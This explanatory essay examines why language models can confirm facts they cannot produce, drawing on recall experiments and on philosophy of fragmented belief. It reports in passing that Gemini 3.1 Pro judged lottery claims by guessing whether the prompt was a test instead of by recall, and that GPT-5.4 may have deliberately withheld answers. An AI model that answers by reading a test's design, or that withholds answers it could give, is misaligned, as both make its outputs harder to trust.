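# When a language model confirms a fact it cannot produce: probed recall, open recall and fragmented belief

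## Confirming a fact and producing it

Large language models can sometimes confirm a fact that they cannot produce. For example, Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model may answer yes when asked "Is Oasis the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" but name the Stone Roses when asked "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion (2026), opens with a version of the which-band question. A wrong answer could mean that training never put the fact into the model, or that the model holds the fact but fails to use it when the question takes this form. Counting right and wrong answers cannot distinguish these cases. The paper's version asks for a "famous" band, which matters because other bands may also have made their debuts at the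 club, and an open question is a fair test only if it has one right answer. The example illustrates a general pattern and is not a finding about any particular model.

The yes/no question already contains the name "Oasis", so the model only has to accept or reject it. Answering a question that contains the candidate answer, whether yes/no or multiple-choice, is *probed recall*, also called recognition or verification. Answering a question that leaves the name out, like the which-band question, is *open recall*, also called free recall or generation. The *recall gap* is the difference between a model's success in probed recall and in open recall on the same facts. Much of this vocabulary comes from the psychology of memory, and people show a similar pattern when a name is on the tip of the tongue. But *Before the Word* (2026), a study of small language models, compares only the outcomes (failing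 to produce a name but selecting it correctly) and does not claim a shared mechanism.

The yes/no question mentions both the band and the club, so it has two open-recall counterparts. One of them, "Where did Oasis play its first gig?", supplies the band and asks for the club. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model may answer that question and still fail to say which band made its debut at the Boardwalk.

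### How a model answers each question

In his lecture *Can Large Language Models Think?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of text and uses them to predict and generate completions. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", for example, the model gives "dog" a probability above 99 percent. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, describes text generation as a loop in which the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and predicts again.

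Two methods are common for picking that token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt leads to the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so answers can vary from run to run. A setting called temperature controls how likely sampling is to pick less probable tokens.

For the yes/no question, then, the answer comes down to a comparison between very few tokens:

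P(yes | question containing "Oasis") > P(no | question containing "Oasis")

For the which-band question the model has to build a name a₁ … aₙ, token by token, and the probability of the whole name is a product:

P(a₁ … aₙ | question) = P(a₁ | question) × P(a₂ | question, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | question, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

To produce a name, a model has to give its first token a higher probability than any other token in the vocabulary, or that token has to be sampled anyway, and the rest of the name has to follow. The open models trained for *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) have vocabularies of about 100,000 to 262,000 tokens. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre think this structural difference between producing a fact and confirming it plausibly widens the recall gap. They also cite a result from statistical learning theory that points the same way: learning the boundary between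 right and wrong answers is generally easier than learning the full distribution needed to generate answers.

The form of the question can greatly affect whether a model produces a fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the which-band question a model gives the token "Oasis" a probability of 0.20 and the token "The" a probability of 0.30. The 0.30 divides among The Stone Roses (0.15), The Smiths (0.10) and The Charlatans (0.05), and the remaining 0.50 is spread over other beginnings, none of them above 0.10. Oasis is the most probable band, but greedy decoding will never produce it. Greedy decoding picks "The", the most probable token, and then continues to The Stone Roses, the most probable band whose name begins that way. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general reason: greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token, which need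 not maximise the probability of the sequence.

Sampling would yield Oasis one time in five. Whether that counts as failure depends on the scoring. Calderon and colleagues draw eight answers to each question, at a temperature that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and require more than half of the gradable answers to be correct. The imagined model would fail that test about 99 times in 100, but in roughly five out of six sets of eight answers it would name Oasis at least once. "Cannot produce" here means "does not usually produce".

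The risk of error also grows with the length of the answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* calculates that if each step carries a 3 percent risk of drawing an implausible token, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one, and the model conditions everything afterwards on that token. By the same arithmetic, the risk for a three-token name is about 9 percent, so this can explain only a small part of the gap between confirming and producing short factual answers.

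Now put the yes/no question to the same imagined model. The name "Oasis" is already in the prompt, no other band competes with it, and "yes" has only to beat "no". Someone who gave Oasis a one-in-five chance and answered honestly would say no. The model may well say yes, because it computes the probability of "yes" afresh from a different prompt, and nothing in the procedure forces the result to agree with the earlier 0.20. (Token probabilities are not quite degrees of belief, since they also reflect which wordings are common. The mismatch is suggestive and no more than that.)

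A multiple-choice question only requires a model to rank the options. Davidson and colleagues cite a distinction from research on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. Ranking a true link above false ones is a relative task, which requires only that the score f satisfy f(true) > f(false). Classifying a single link as true or false is an absolute task, which requires f(true) > δ and a suitable choice of the threshold δ. If the options were Oasis, the Stone Roses, the Smiths and the Charlatans, a model that carried over its score of 0.20 for the correct band would choose correctly, because the other three score lower. Success on a multiple-choice question is therefore more compatible with failure on the open question than a confident yes is, though both count as probed recall.

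A correct yes is also weak evidence by itself, since a model that accepted every band would give it too. Probed recall must include rejecting wrong candidates, and the choice of candidates matters. Davidson and colleagues observe that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". Similarly, a model could reject Abba for the Boardwalk on general grounds (wrong country, wrong decade) and still accept the Stone Roses.

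The idea that a few tokens determine the result is most accurate when the model must answer at once. Calderon and colleagues ask for only the answer, and in part of their experiment they turn off any preliminary reasoning. Davidson and colleagues had their models write out reasoning before a final "True" or "False". The model still ends by choosing between two words, but by then it has added its own text to the prompt, which may include information about Oasis that the question did not contain.

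### Three gaps under one name

Machine-learning researchers often call the recall gap a "generation-verification gap", but they use the same phrase for at least two other phenomena. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. An explanation that works for one can be wrong for another.

The computational gap concerns problems that are harder to solve than to check. It is quicker to multiply 53 by 61 and confirm that the result is 3,233 than to find those two factors from 3,233, and nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer. It is also often easier to follow a proof or test a program than to write one. Davidson and colleagues trace this gap to the distinction between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. They write that for many problems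 generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. This goes further than the mathematics, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most computer scientists expect them to.

Checking is easy in these cases because a procedure can test the candidate from scratch, so the checker need not know the answer beforehand. There is no such procedure for the Oasis example, since no calculation on the words "Oasis" and "Boardwalk" will establish that the gig took place. A model without a search tool has to rely on what it learned in training, both to confirm the name and to produce it. The explanation for the gap in mathematics and code therefore does not apply here, which is why the factual gap is puzzling.

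The aesthetic gap concerns quality. People can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write anything like it, and Davidson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models preferred the output of stronger models to their own but could not match it. There is no answer key for quality, and the ability to judge it presumably draws on training text too diffuse to trace. Facts are easier to study, because an answer about Oasis is right or wrong and a researcher can in principle find the sentences from which a model learned it. To be sure which sentences those were, Davidson and colleagues invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained models on paraphrases of them.

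On some tasks, though, models seem to generate better than they verify. Peter West and co-authors document such tasks in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), which Davidson and colleagues discuss. These tasks are of a different kind from short factual questions, and Davidson and colleagues leave open why models verify better on one kind and generate better on the other.

### Belief as a working term

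If a person confirmed the Oasis fact and then failed to produce it, we might ask whether they had believed it all along. Asking the same about a language model requires only a modest definition of "belief", as a state that guides a system's answers and other behaviour as if something were true. This definition does not imply that the system is conscious.

Philosophers commonly treat belief as a *propositional attitude*, an attitude toward a proposition such as *Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk*. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers will need such attitudes to understand AI systems, much as people need them to understand one another. He separates dispositional from occurrent attitudes. A dispositional attitude can be inactive, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent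 attitude is active, such as a judgment that someone is currently making. He suggests that a neural network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) would encode dispositional attitudes, and its activations (the values it computes while processing a particular text) would encode occurrent ones. In the Oasis case, the weights are the same whichever question the user asks, and only the prompt and the activations change. A claim about what the model believes dispositionally therefore has to fit both answers.

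Not everyone would accept so modest a definition. *Are language models rational?* (2024) holds that carrying information is not enough for belief, because truth is belief's standard of correctness and an untrue belief is therefore defective. A state inside a model might represent the world without being subject to that standard. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, but focus mostly on the representations. *Talking about Large Language Models* warns about the everyday use of words like "belief", because conversation with a model can create the illusion of being in the presence of a thinking creature.

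In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes the term *quasi-belief*, which sets much of this aside. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if an observer can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of a system that believes it. Some philosophers offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term and takes no position on whether a quasi-belief is ever a belief. The term is slightly looser than the working sense above, because it depends only on behaviour and requires no particular internal state.

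Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects to this looseness, arguing that even ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or a real one. That is a fair complaint about the long run, but the recall gap raises a more pressing difficulty. The model's answer to the yes/no question supports the interpretation that it believes the Oasis fact, and its answer to the which-band question does not. Chalmers allows that models may lack quasi-beliefs in domains where their behaviour is too inconsistent, although he expects a fairly large consistent core. It is unclear whether the Oasis case belongs to that core.

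There are three ways to read this. The model's belief may be fragmented, with different parts guiding its behaviour in different conditions, so that the information about the gig is available when the model is asked the yes/no question but not when it is asked which band it was. Or the model may store a single fact that it can retrieve for the first question but not the second, much as a person can recognise a name they can't recall. Or the model may have no single belief about Oasis and just compute a separate answer to each prompt.

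## How large the gap is once guessing is removed

A model that knew nothing about music could still get half marks on yes/no questions about bands by guessing, but a blind guess at a name in answer to an open question would almost never be right. Comparing raw scores therefore makes the recall gap look larger than it is.

The usual remedy is to ask about each fact twice, once with the true candidate (Oasis) and once with a false one (the Stone Roses, say). *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two success rates:

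balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true candidates accepted + share of false candidates rejected)

A model with a complete yes-bias accepts every candidate, so it gets the true ones right and the false ones wrong and scores 0.5. A model that always says no also scores 0.5, and one that answers at random scores 0.5 on average.

Davidson and colleagues use a more general formula, because users may not propose true and false candidates equally often. If α is the share of false proposals, the score is (1 − α) × true accepted + α × false rejected. They then subtract max(α, 1 − α), the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. When only one proposal in ten is false, a model that accepts every proposal scores 0.9, so a useful verifier must score higher. When half are false, they subtract 0.5.

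That leaves a score of 0 for guessing but only 0.5 for perfection, whereas open recall runs from 0 to 1. To put the two on the same scale, the result has to be doubled:

corrected score = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 = true accepted − false accepted

Subtracting the rate at which a model accepts false candidates from the rate at which it accepts true ones removes both lucky guesses and yes-bias. Suppose a model has learned a share k of the facts and, for the rest, answers yes with probability g regardless of the candidate. It accepts true candidates at the rate k + (1 − k)g and false ones at the rate (1 − k)g, so the difference is k for any value of g. Multiple-choice scores need a similar correction. With four options, guessing gives an average score of 0.25, so a raw score of 0.70 becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60.

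The formula's weak point is its assumption that a model either knows a fact or guesses blindly. A model with partial knowledge can rule out some false candidates, so its corrected score depends on which ones it is given. If the false candidate were "Banana" instead of "London", the formula would credit a model that knew only that capitals are cities with knowing the capital of France. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) reports that when GPT-4 was asked to pick the correct summary of a document, it succeeded 100 percent of the time against wrong summaries on unrelated subjects and 19 percent of the time against subtly wrong ones.

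### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how often a given fact occurred in their models' training text, so Davidson and colleagues used how much people write about an event as a proxy. The closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, gets heavy coverage every day. Final scores in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, get less, and the winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery get very little. The events run from 2002 to 2024, and because the web grew enormously over that period, the more recent ones should also appear in more text.

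For each year the researchers sampled 100 index closing values, 50 basketball games and 40 lottery draws. About each they asked one open question, one yes/no question with the true value and one yes/no question with an altered value. To produce the altered values, they changed the index by up to 2 percent, the basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers by up to 20. They tested three sizes each of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, the flagship families of OpenAI and Google when the study appeared in May 2026.

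The results fall into three regimes. When there is too little text about an event, the models can neither produce nor verify the answer. With more text, verification improves before open recall, and a gap opens between them. With still more text, open recall catches up and the gap closes. Older events tend to be in the first two regimes and recent ones in the third, and the transition comes earlier for the index than for basketball. Lottery numbers do not fully reach the third regime in any year. Verification also came first in smaller models trained on invented facts, where the researchers could control exposure directly.

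This makes it quite plausible that exposure drives the pattern, though the researchers inferred coverage rather than measuring it. The three topics also differ in how much partial knowledge helps a model. Knowing only which team won is enough to reject any altered score that reverses the result, and knowing roughly where the index stood that week is enough to reject some of the altered values, but neither is enough to answer the open question. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also accepted the same false statements more often than they would have if their errors were independent (3.3 times as often for the index, 2.3 times for basketball and 1.4 times for the lottery), so some false statements were evidently harder than others for any model to reject.

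A model can also judge a statement true or false without recalling the event. When asked about a lottery draw from two decades earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in one case that such specific numbers were probably a fabricated test of its accuracy, and rejected them. In another, it reasoned that statements in prompts like this usually match the dataset they come from, and accepted them. Yes-bias was strong on these questions. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false draw in 40 percent of cases.

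The smaller models in each family were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model. Davidson and colleagues report that distillation widens the gap, but they note that the gap they give by model size is not corrected for guessing. The table shows their averages over the three topics. The last two columns apply the correction above to their rounded figures, so those values may be off by a point or two.

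| Model | Open recall | True accepted | False rejected | Raw gap | Corrected score | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
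| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 | −0.02 |

On average, then, almost nothing remains of the gap. The widening with distillation disappears too, and it is easy to see why it showed up in the raw figures. As a model forgets, its open recall falls towards 0 while its balanced accuracy falls only towards 0.5, so the distance between them grows even if both measure the same shrinking stock of knowledge. (The nano model did worse than a coin on the yes/no questions. Guessing cannot explain that, and its row is best left out of the comparison.)

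Distillation did give the Gemini models a bias toward saying yes. The largest accepted true statements and rejected false ones about equally often, but the smallest accepted 78 percent of the true ones and rejected only 56 percent of the false ones. Most of its lost accuracy was on false statements. GPT 5.4 already had a yes-bias at full size, and distillation left it about the same. In open recall, the smaller models mostly gave correct answers that the larger ones could also produce, with only 6 or 7 percent new correct answers at the middle size and fewer at the smallest.

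### One game, two claims

The average gap can be near zero even if the gap is real for some facts. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of a 2013 NBA game, and that Alice is right. On games from about that time, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score in 50 percent of cases, accepted 80 percent of true scores and rejected 88 percent of false ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 0.84, and the raw gap was 0.34.

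Guessing could not produce the exact scores of half the games, although Davidson and colleagues compare the 50 percent to a coin flip. Only the 0.84 for probed recall needs correcting, and it becomes 0.68. The model's answers are consistent with recognizing 68 percent of the scores and being able to produce 50 percent, which leaves a gap of 0.18. Given the sampling error they report, the true gap is probably between 0.08 and 0.28. So guessing accounts for about half of the raw gap in this case, and the rest seems to be real.

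Suppose Alice and Bob each ask the model whether their own score is correct. There are four possible outcomes. The first column of figures gives the product of the two rates, following Davidson and colleagues.

| Outcome | If the verdicts are independent | Possible range otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice's score accepted | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% | 68–80% |
| Only Bob's score accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% | 0–12% |
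| Both accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% | 0–12% |
| Neither accepted | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% | 8–20% |

Multiplying assumes that the model's verdicts on Alice's and Bob's scores are independent, which is doubtful because both concern the same game. If the model falsely remembers Bob's score, it will tend to accept his claim and reject hers, and Bob could win as many as 12 disputes in 100. If it accepts almost anything about obscure games, it will tend to accept both claims, and Bob will hardly ever win alone. Under the know-or-guess assumption behind the correction, the model knows 68 percent of the games and says yes to 37.5 percent of the proposals about the others. Alice then wins 75.5 percent of the disputes outright and Bob wins 7.5 percent, about three times his share under independence.

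Alice's share minus Bob's is always 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68, which is the corrected score. If a coin settles the disputes in which the model accepts both claims or neither, Alice wins 84 percent of all disputes, which is the balanced accuracy. These two numbers do not depend on how the model's verdicts on the two claims are correlated, but the 2.4 percent does. Researchers therefore have to look at both verdicts on the same fact to find out how often a model affirms a falsehood while denying the matching truth.

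### A gap without two stores of knowledge

A corrected gap of 0.18 may have a simpler explanation than the model having information that the open question doesn't elicit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all a model has on the Boardwalk gig is a single list of probabilities: 0.25 for Oasis, 0.30 for the Stone Roses and 0.05 for each of nine other bands. For simplicity, each name counts as one unit, so token-by-token selection plays no part.

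A model that always gives its most probable answer will say the Stone Roses every time when asked which band it was, so its open recall of this fact is zero. (With sampling, it would name Oasis in a quarter of its answers.) If it instead has to choose between Oasis and one other band, it correctly picks Oasis over nine of the ten rivals, all except the Stone Roses. After correction for chance, its score is 0.80.

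A yes/no question also needs a threshold. If the model accepts any band with a probability above 0.10, it will accept Oasis and the Stone Roses and reject the other nine. With false candidates drawn evenly from all ten rivals, balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95 and the corrected score is 0.90. The gap is close to its maximum, even though no guessing contributes to it and a single state produces every answer. Oasis must be more probable than every rival to be the answer to the open question, but more probable than only one rival to be chosen from a pair.

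Small changes to the test remove this gap. If the false candidate is always the Stone Roses, the model picks the wrong band in every pairwise choice and answers yes to both bands, so its corrected score is zero. If the model answers yes only when it gives a candidate a probability above one half, it rejects every candidate and the corrected score is again zero. Even a large corrected recall gap is therefore not, on its own, evidence of fragmented belief or of a well-stored fact that the model cannot retrieve.

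Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general relation of this sort. They turn a model's probabilities into a yes/no classifier by accepting every statement whose probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then imagine testing the classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. The two error rates obey

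generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real ones for the statements it accepts. Both corrections are small when false answers far outnumber true ones and the model is well calibrated. A person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for every right one. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are well calibrated after their initial training.

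The classification error on a half-and-half test is just 1 minus balanced accuracy. Leaving out the small terms, the inequality can therefore be rearranged as

open recall ≤ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The right-hand side is the corrected score. If a model uses the same probabilities to generate answers and to verify them, its open recall can't exceed this score. The theorem allows open recall to equal the score or fall well below it. On average, the full-size GPT 5.4 and Gemini models match their corrected scores almost exactly, with open recall of 0.45 and 0.65 against corrected scores of 0.46 and 0.65. This match shows little, because Kalai and colleagues' classifier uses the probabilities with which a model generates text, whereas Davidson and colleagues asked models yes/no questions and used near misses, not random errors, as false candidates. GPT 5.4 mini's open recall is slightly above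 its corrected score, which can happen if its yes/no answers draw on something other than its generating probabilities or make poorer use of them.

The single-list account makes a prediction that can be tested. If a model answers the open question with the Stone Roses and accepts Oasis when asked about it, it should also accept the Stone Roses, because any threshold low enough to let in Oasis at 0.25 also lets in the Stone Roses at 0.30. If the model reliably rejects its own earlier answer but accepts Oasis, a single ranking of the bands cannot have produced both answers. The basketball figures do not settle whether this happens, because the altered scores were random and would seldom match the model's own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues define a second measure, in which the candidate comes from the model itself, but they focus on candidates from users.

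Some relevant evidence comes from medical imaging. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images from five datasets and asked each model to judge all of them. The models judged each answer in a fresh conversation, without being told who had written it. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how believable each model's errors are. All six were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. A model that accepted 30 percent of comparable errors by others would accept about 50 percent of its own at the lowest odds ratio and 79 percent at the highest.

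That is the predicted direction. But a model that misreads a scan will probably misread it the same way the second time, which could produce the same result without any ranked list of remembered facts. Also, a model that is more likely to accept its own errors does not necessarily accept them every time. Testing the prediction requires short factual questions, with the model's own wrong answer as the false candidate.

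### Where researchers found no gap, or the reverse

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found practically no gap on trivia questions. They tested four sizes of the open model Qwen-2 on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a standard collection of factual questions. Each model gave 128 answers to every question, then judged each answer and scored it by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct". The researchers discarded the low-scoring answers and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The largest model's accuracy rose from 41.45 to 41.73 percent with one rule for discarding answers and fell by 0.05 points with another. Every improvement was below one percentage point.

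Song and colleagues had expected this. In their view, whether a model can produce a fact depends only on whether it learned the fact in training, and a second look adds little. Davidson and colleagues reply that the facts in such collections have had enough coverage for verification and open recall to converge. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since the largest model answered correctly only two times in five and the 7-billion-parameter model fewer than three times in ten. Even allowing for strict marking, models that had fully learned the material would score higher.

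A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues tested whether a model can tell a true answer from a false one that someone else proposes. Song and colleagues tested whether it can tell its own true answers from its own false ones, so the false candidates were already probable enough for the model to give. If the single-list account is right, these are the hardest false candidates a model could face.

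The account does not predict a result of zero. If the imagined model threw out every band below 0.10, only Oasis and the Stone Roses would remain, and the share of correct answers would rise from 25 to 45 percent. There would be no improvement only if the model's judgments carried hardly any information about which of its answers are right. The method of judging may partly explain the result. Song and colleagues found that, on school arithmetic problems, several mid-sized models improved with written-out judgments but not with scoring by the probability of "Correct". The result of zero is a good reason to doubt that models can generally improve their factual answers by checking them, but it does not show whether a model that failed to name Oasis would recognise the name.

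*The Generative AI Paradox* is the usual reference for the opposite claim, that models produce better than they understand. West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and common sense. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models was better than people at writing an answer but worse at selecting the right one from a list. Both models are now old, and their scores are only of historical interest.

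This result compares the models with people, so a model could fit the pattern and still be better at selecting than at writing, as long as people were even better at selecting. Human judges also accepted any of the many suitable replies to a line of dialogue, but only one option counted as correct on the selection task. The question about the Boardwalk has only one correct answer in either format, so there is little reason to expect the reversal there.

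### Why open recall is hard to score

Open answers are harder to mark than yes/no answers because they may be vague, incomplete, or true but missing from the answer key, and the model may decline to answer. These difficulties are greatest with very broad questions. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) built a test called BeQu, which has a model list all the facts it knows about a subject, such as a person, a building or an event, rather than answer specific questions. The test compares the list with facts taken from the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these texts support. Recall is the share of the texts' facts that follow from the model's list.

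None of the 20 models had a recall above 35 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 26 percent, with a precision of 67 percent. The scoring does not show that models can produce only a third of what is known about a subject, or that they could produce the rest but do not.

One problem is that the reference texts are incomplete. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that 20 documents contain 41 percent of the information found in 200. A model may well state a true fact that is missing from the smaller set, and the judge, itself a language model, then has to mark it "neutral". Of all the statements it checked for precision, the judge marked 44 percent neutral and found only 7 percent contradicted. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, and the judge marked this neutral because the passages mentioned only Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat. Another model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line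 but got no credit for the reference fact that it is a branch line. The judge agreed with human markers on 83 percent of a sample of 200 verdicts.

The wording of the request also affects the results. When GPT-5.4 could choose freely what to list, its precision was 55 percent and its recall 25 percent. When the prompt restricted it to a fixed set of relations, precision rose to 77 percent and recall fell to 12 percent. The model and its training had not changed, but half of the facts it had listed before did not fit the restricted format. The test also has no yes/no questions about the same facts, so it measures at most one of the two quantities needed to calculate a recall gap. The model might still produce a fact missing from its list if asked about it directly.

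Empty answers and refusals are the hardest responses to interpret. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it abstained deliberately, perhaps because of safety training. At the other extreme, Llama 4 Scout supplied facts about 91 of 100 nonexistent subjects. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment on prices, scores and lottery numbers, several models declined some of the open questions, and GPT 5.4 nano declined most of those on the less covered topics, but no model declined a yes/no question. Because a refusal counts as a failure of open recall, some of the measured gap may come from training that taught models to be cautious when they have to supply a name or a number, but not when they only have to say yes.

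## The view that the model's belief is fragmented

Philosophers discussed the recall gap in people before researchers measured it in language models, and some explain it by dividing a person's beliefs into parts. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines asking a woman called Lucille two questions about *The Sound of Music*. When asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know, but when asked whether the name was Gretl, she nods and says yes, of course. Both questions call for the same information, as do both questions about the Boardwalk.

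Theories of belief commonly describe a person's opinions with a single *credence function*, which gives every proposition a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. No single credence that the child was called Gretl, held before anyone asked, fits both of Lucille's responses, because a high one doesn't fit her hesitation and a low one doesn't fit her confident yes. Egan concludes that Lucille has the information, but that it guides only some of what she does.

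This argument depends on how sure she is. A single list of probabilities can lead a system to accept Oasis while ranking the Stone Roses higher, so a bare yes does little to support the view that belief is fragmented. But an honest person in that position would say "possibly", not "of course". Better evidence would be a firm yes to the right name and a firm no to the wrong ones, combined with failure to answer the open question.

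### Why Lewis and Stalnaker divided belief

The idea goes back to David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), which uses Lewis's own picture of Princeton as its example. He had believed that the railway tracks ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Egan adds that such a person, when asked the way north, might point at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, but along the tracks if he is on the train. In both places he would say that the street and the tracks run parallel.

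Lewis and Robert Stalnaker describe belief in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A belief state is the set B of worlds that a person has not ruled out, and the person believes P if P is true in every world in B. There is no possible world in which all three claims about Princeton are true, so if Lewis had believed them all in a single belief state, that state would have been empty. Every proposition is trivially true in every world of an empty set, so Lewis would then have believed everything, which he plainly did not.

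Two belief states remove the difficulty. The street and the tracks both run north–south in every world of one state, and east–west in every world of the other. Each state is consistent. Both include the belief that the street and the tracks are parallel, so that belief always guides him, but his idea of which way is north depends on where he is. As Lewis put it, the body of beliefs "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

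Egan argues that it doesn't help much to instead keep a single state and allow it to contain contradictions, because Lewis behaved like a person with one sensible map of Princeton in some places and a different sensible map in others. He never behaved like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible.

Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) uses division to solve a further problem. If every world in B makes both P and "if P then Q" true, every world in B also makes Q true. A person with a single belief state would therefore believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody does. Egan describes a friend whose television went dark in a power cut, and who then went upstairs to check his email on a computer that needed the same electricity. On Stalnaker's approach, the friend's belief that the power was out and his belief that computers need power were in different states,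 so neither state contained the conclusion that the computer wouldn't work. Each action can still be rational because a coherent picture guides it, even if no single picture guides all of a person's actions.

Fragmentation doesn't explain every failure to draw a conclusion. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a bad chess player may take both the rules and the position into account and still choose the worse move. That player has brought the information together but failed to work out what follows from it. This is a serious objection to fragmentation as a general account of reasoning, but it doesn't affect the Oasis case, where there is nothing to work out.

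### Information for one purpose and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, start with the phone books of the early 1980s. An ordinary phone book listed entries by name, and a reverse phone book listed the same entries by number. Computer hackers prized the reverse phone book because they could quickly look up who had a given number, then use the name to win that person's confidence. With an ordinary phone book, they would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find the name. The two books contain the same information but make it available for different purposes.

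Memory can work the same way. Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if they ask for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans, insists that he knows it, and can't answer. So he could readdress a misdelivered letter to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

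Strictly, both of Jack's questions test open recall, since he must produce the apartment from the name or the name from the apartment. His case therefore resembles that of a model that can answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Elga and Rayo give a case with probed recall, based on a puzzle about whether any English word ends in the letters MT. Most people need a while to find "dreamt", although they have long known the word and its spelling. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the puzzle into a crossword clue and say that someone who can't fill in the blanks still has the information for the purpose of answering "Is 'dreamt' a word of English ending in MT?"

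The puzzle is a weaker parallel to the Oasis case than it looks, because anyone who can spell can check the last two letters of "dreamt" on the spot, whereas nothing in the word "Oasis" lets a model check where the band first played. Elga and Rayo's account intentionally doesn't separate these cases. By "accessible" they mean immediately available, whether the agent stored the information in advance or puts it together when needed. They borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to book buyers who care only that their books arrive quickly, not whether the seller had them in a warehouse or printed them on demand. Lucille is the closer match to the Oasis case, because she can't derive Gretl's name from the question.

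### Why a description has to mention conditions

Elga and Rayo argue that no adequate description of a mind like Jack's can leave out the conditions under which he has the information. They call this *indexing*. Consider two sentences for him to complete:

(1) Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment ___.

(2) The tenant of 23-H is called ___.

Jack can complete only (1). If we say simply that he believes Beatrice Ogden is the person in 23-H, we should expect him to complete both, and if we say that he doesn't believe it, we should expect him to complete neither.

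Elga and Rayo also respond to the objection that Jack has no belief on the matter until (1) makes him form one. They ask what about his earlier mental state made forming the belief so quick and easy. If nothing did, his memories were not part of his mental state, which is hard to accept. If he had a memory that became a belief when he recalled it, a full description of his mental state must still specify which questions would make him recall it, so the description is still indexed. They find the same indexing in theories on which people believe propositions under a particular guise, or have beliefs about the answers to particular questions.

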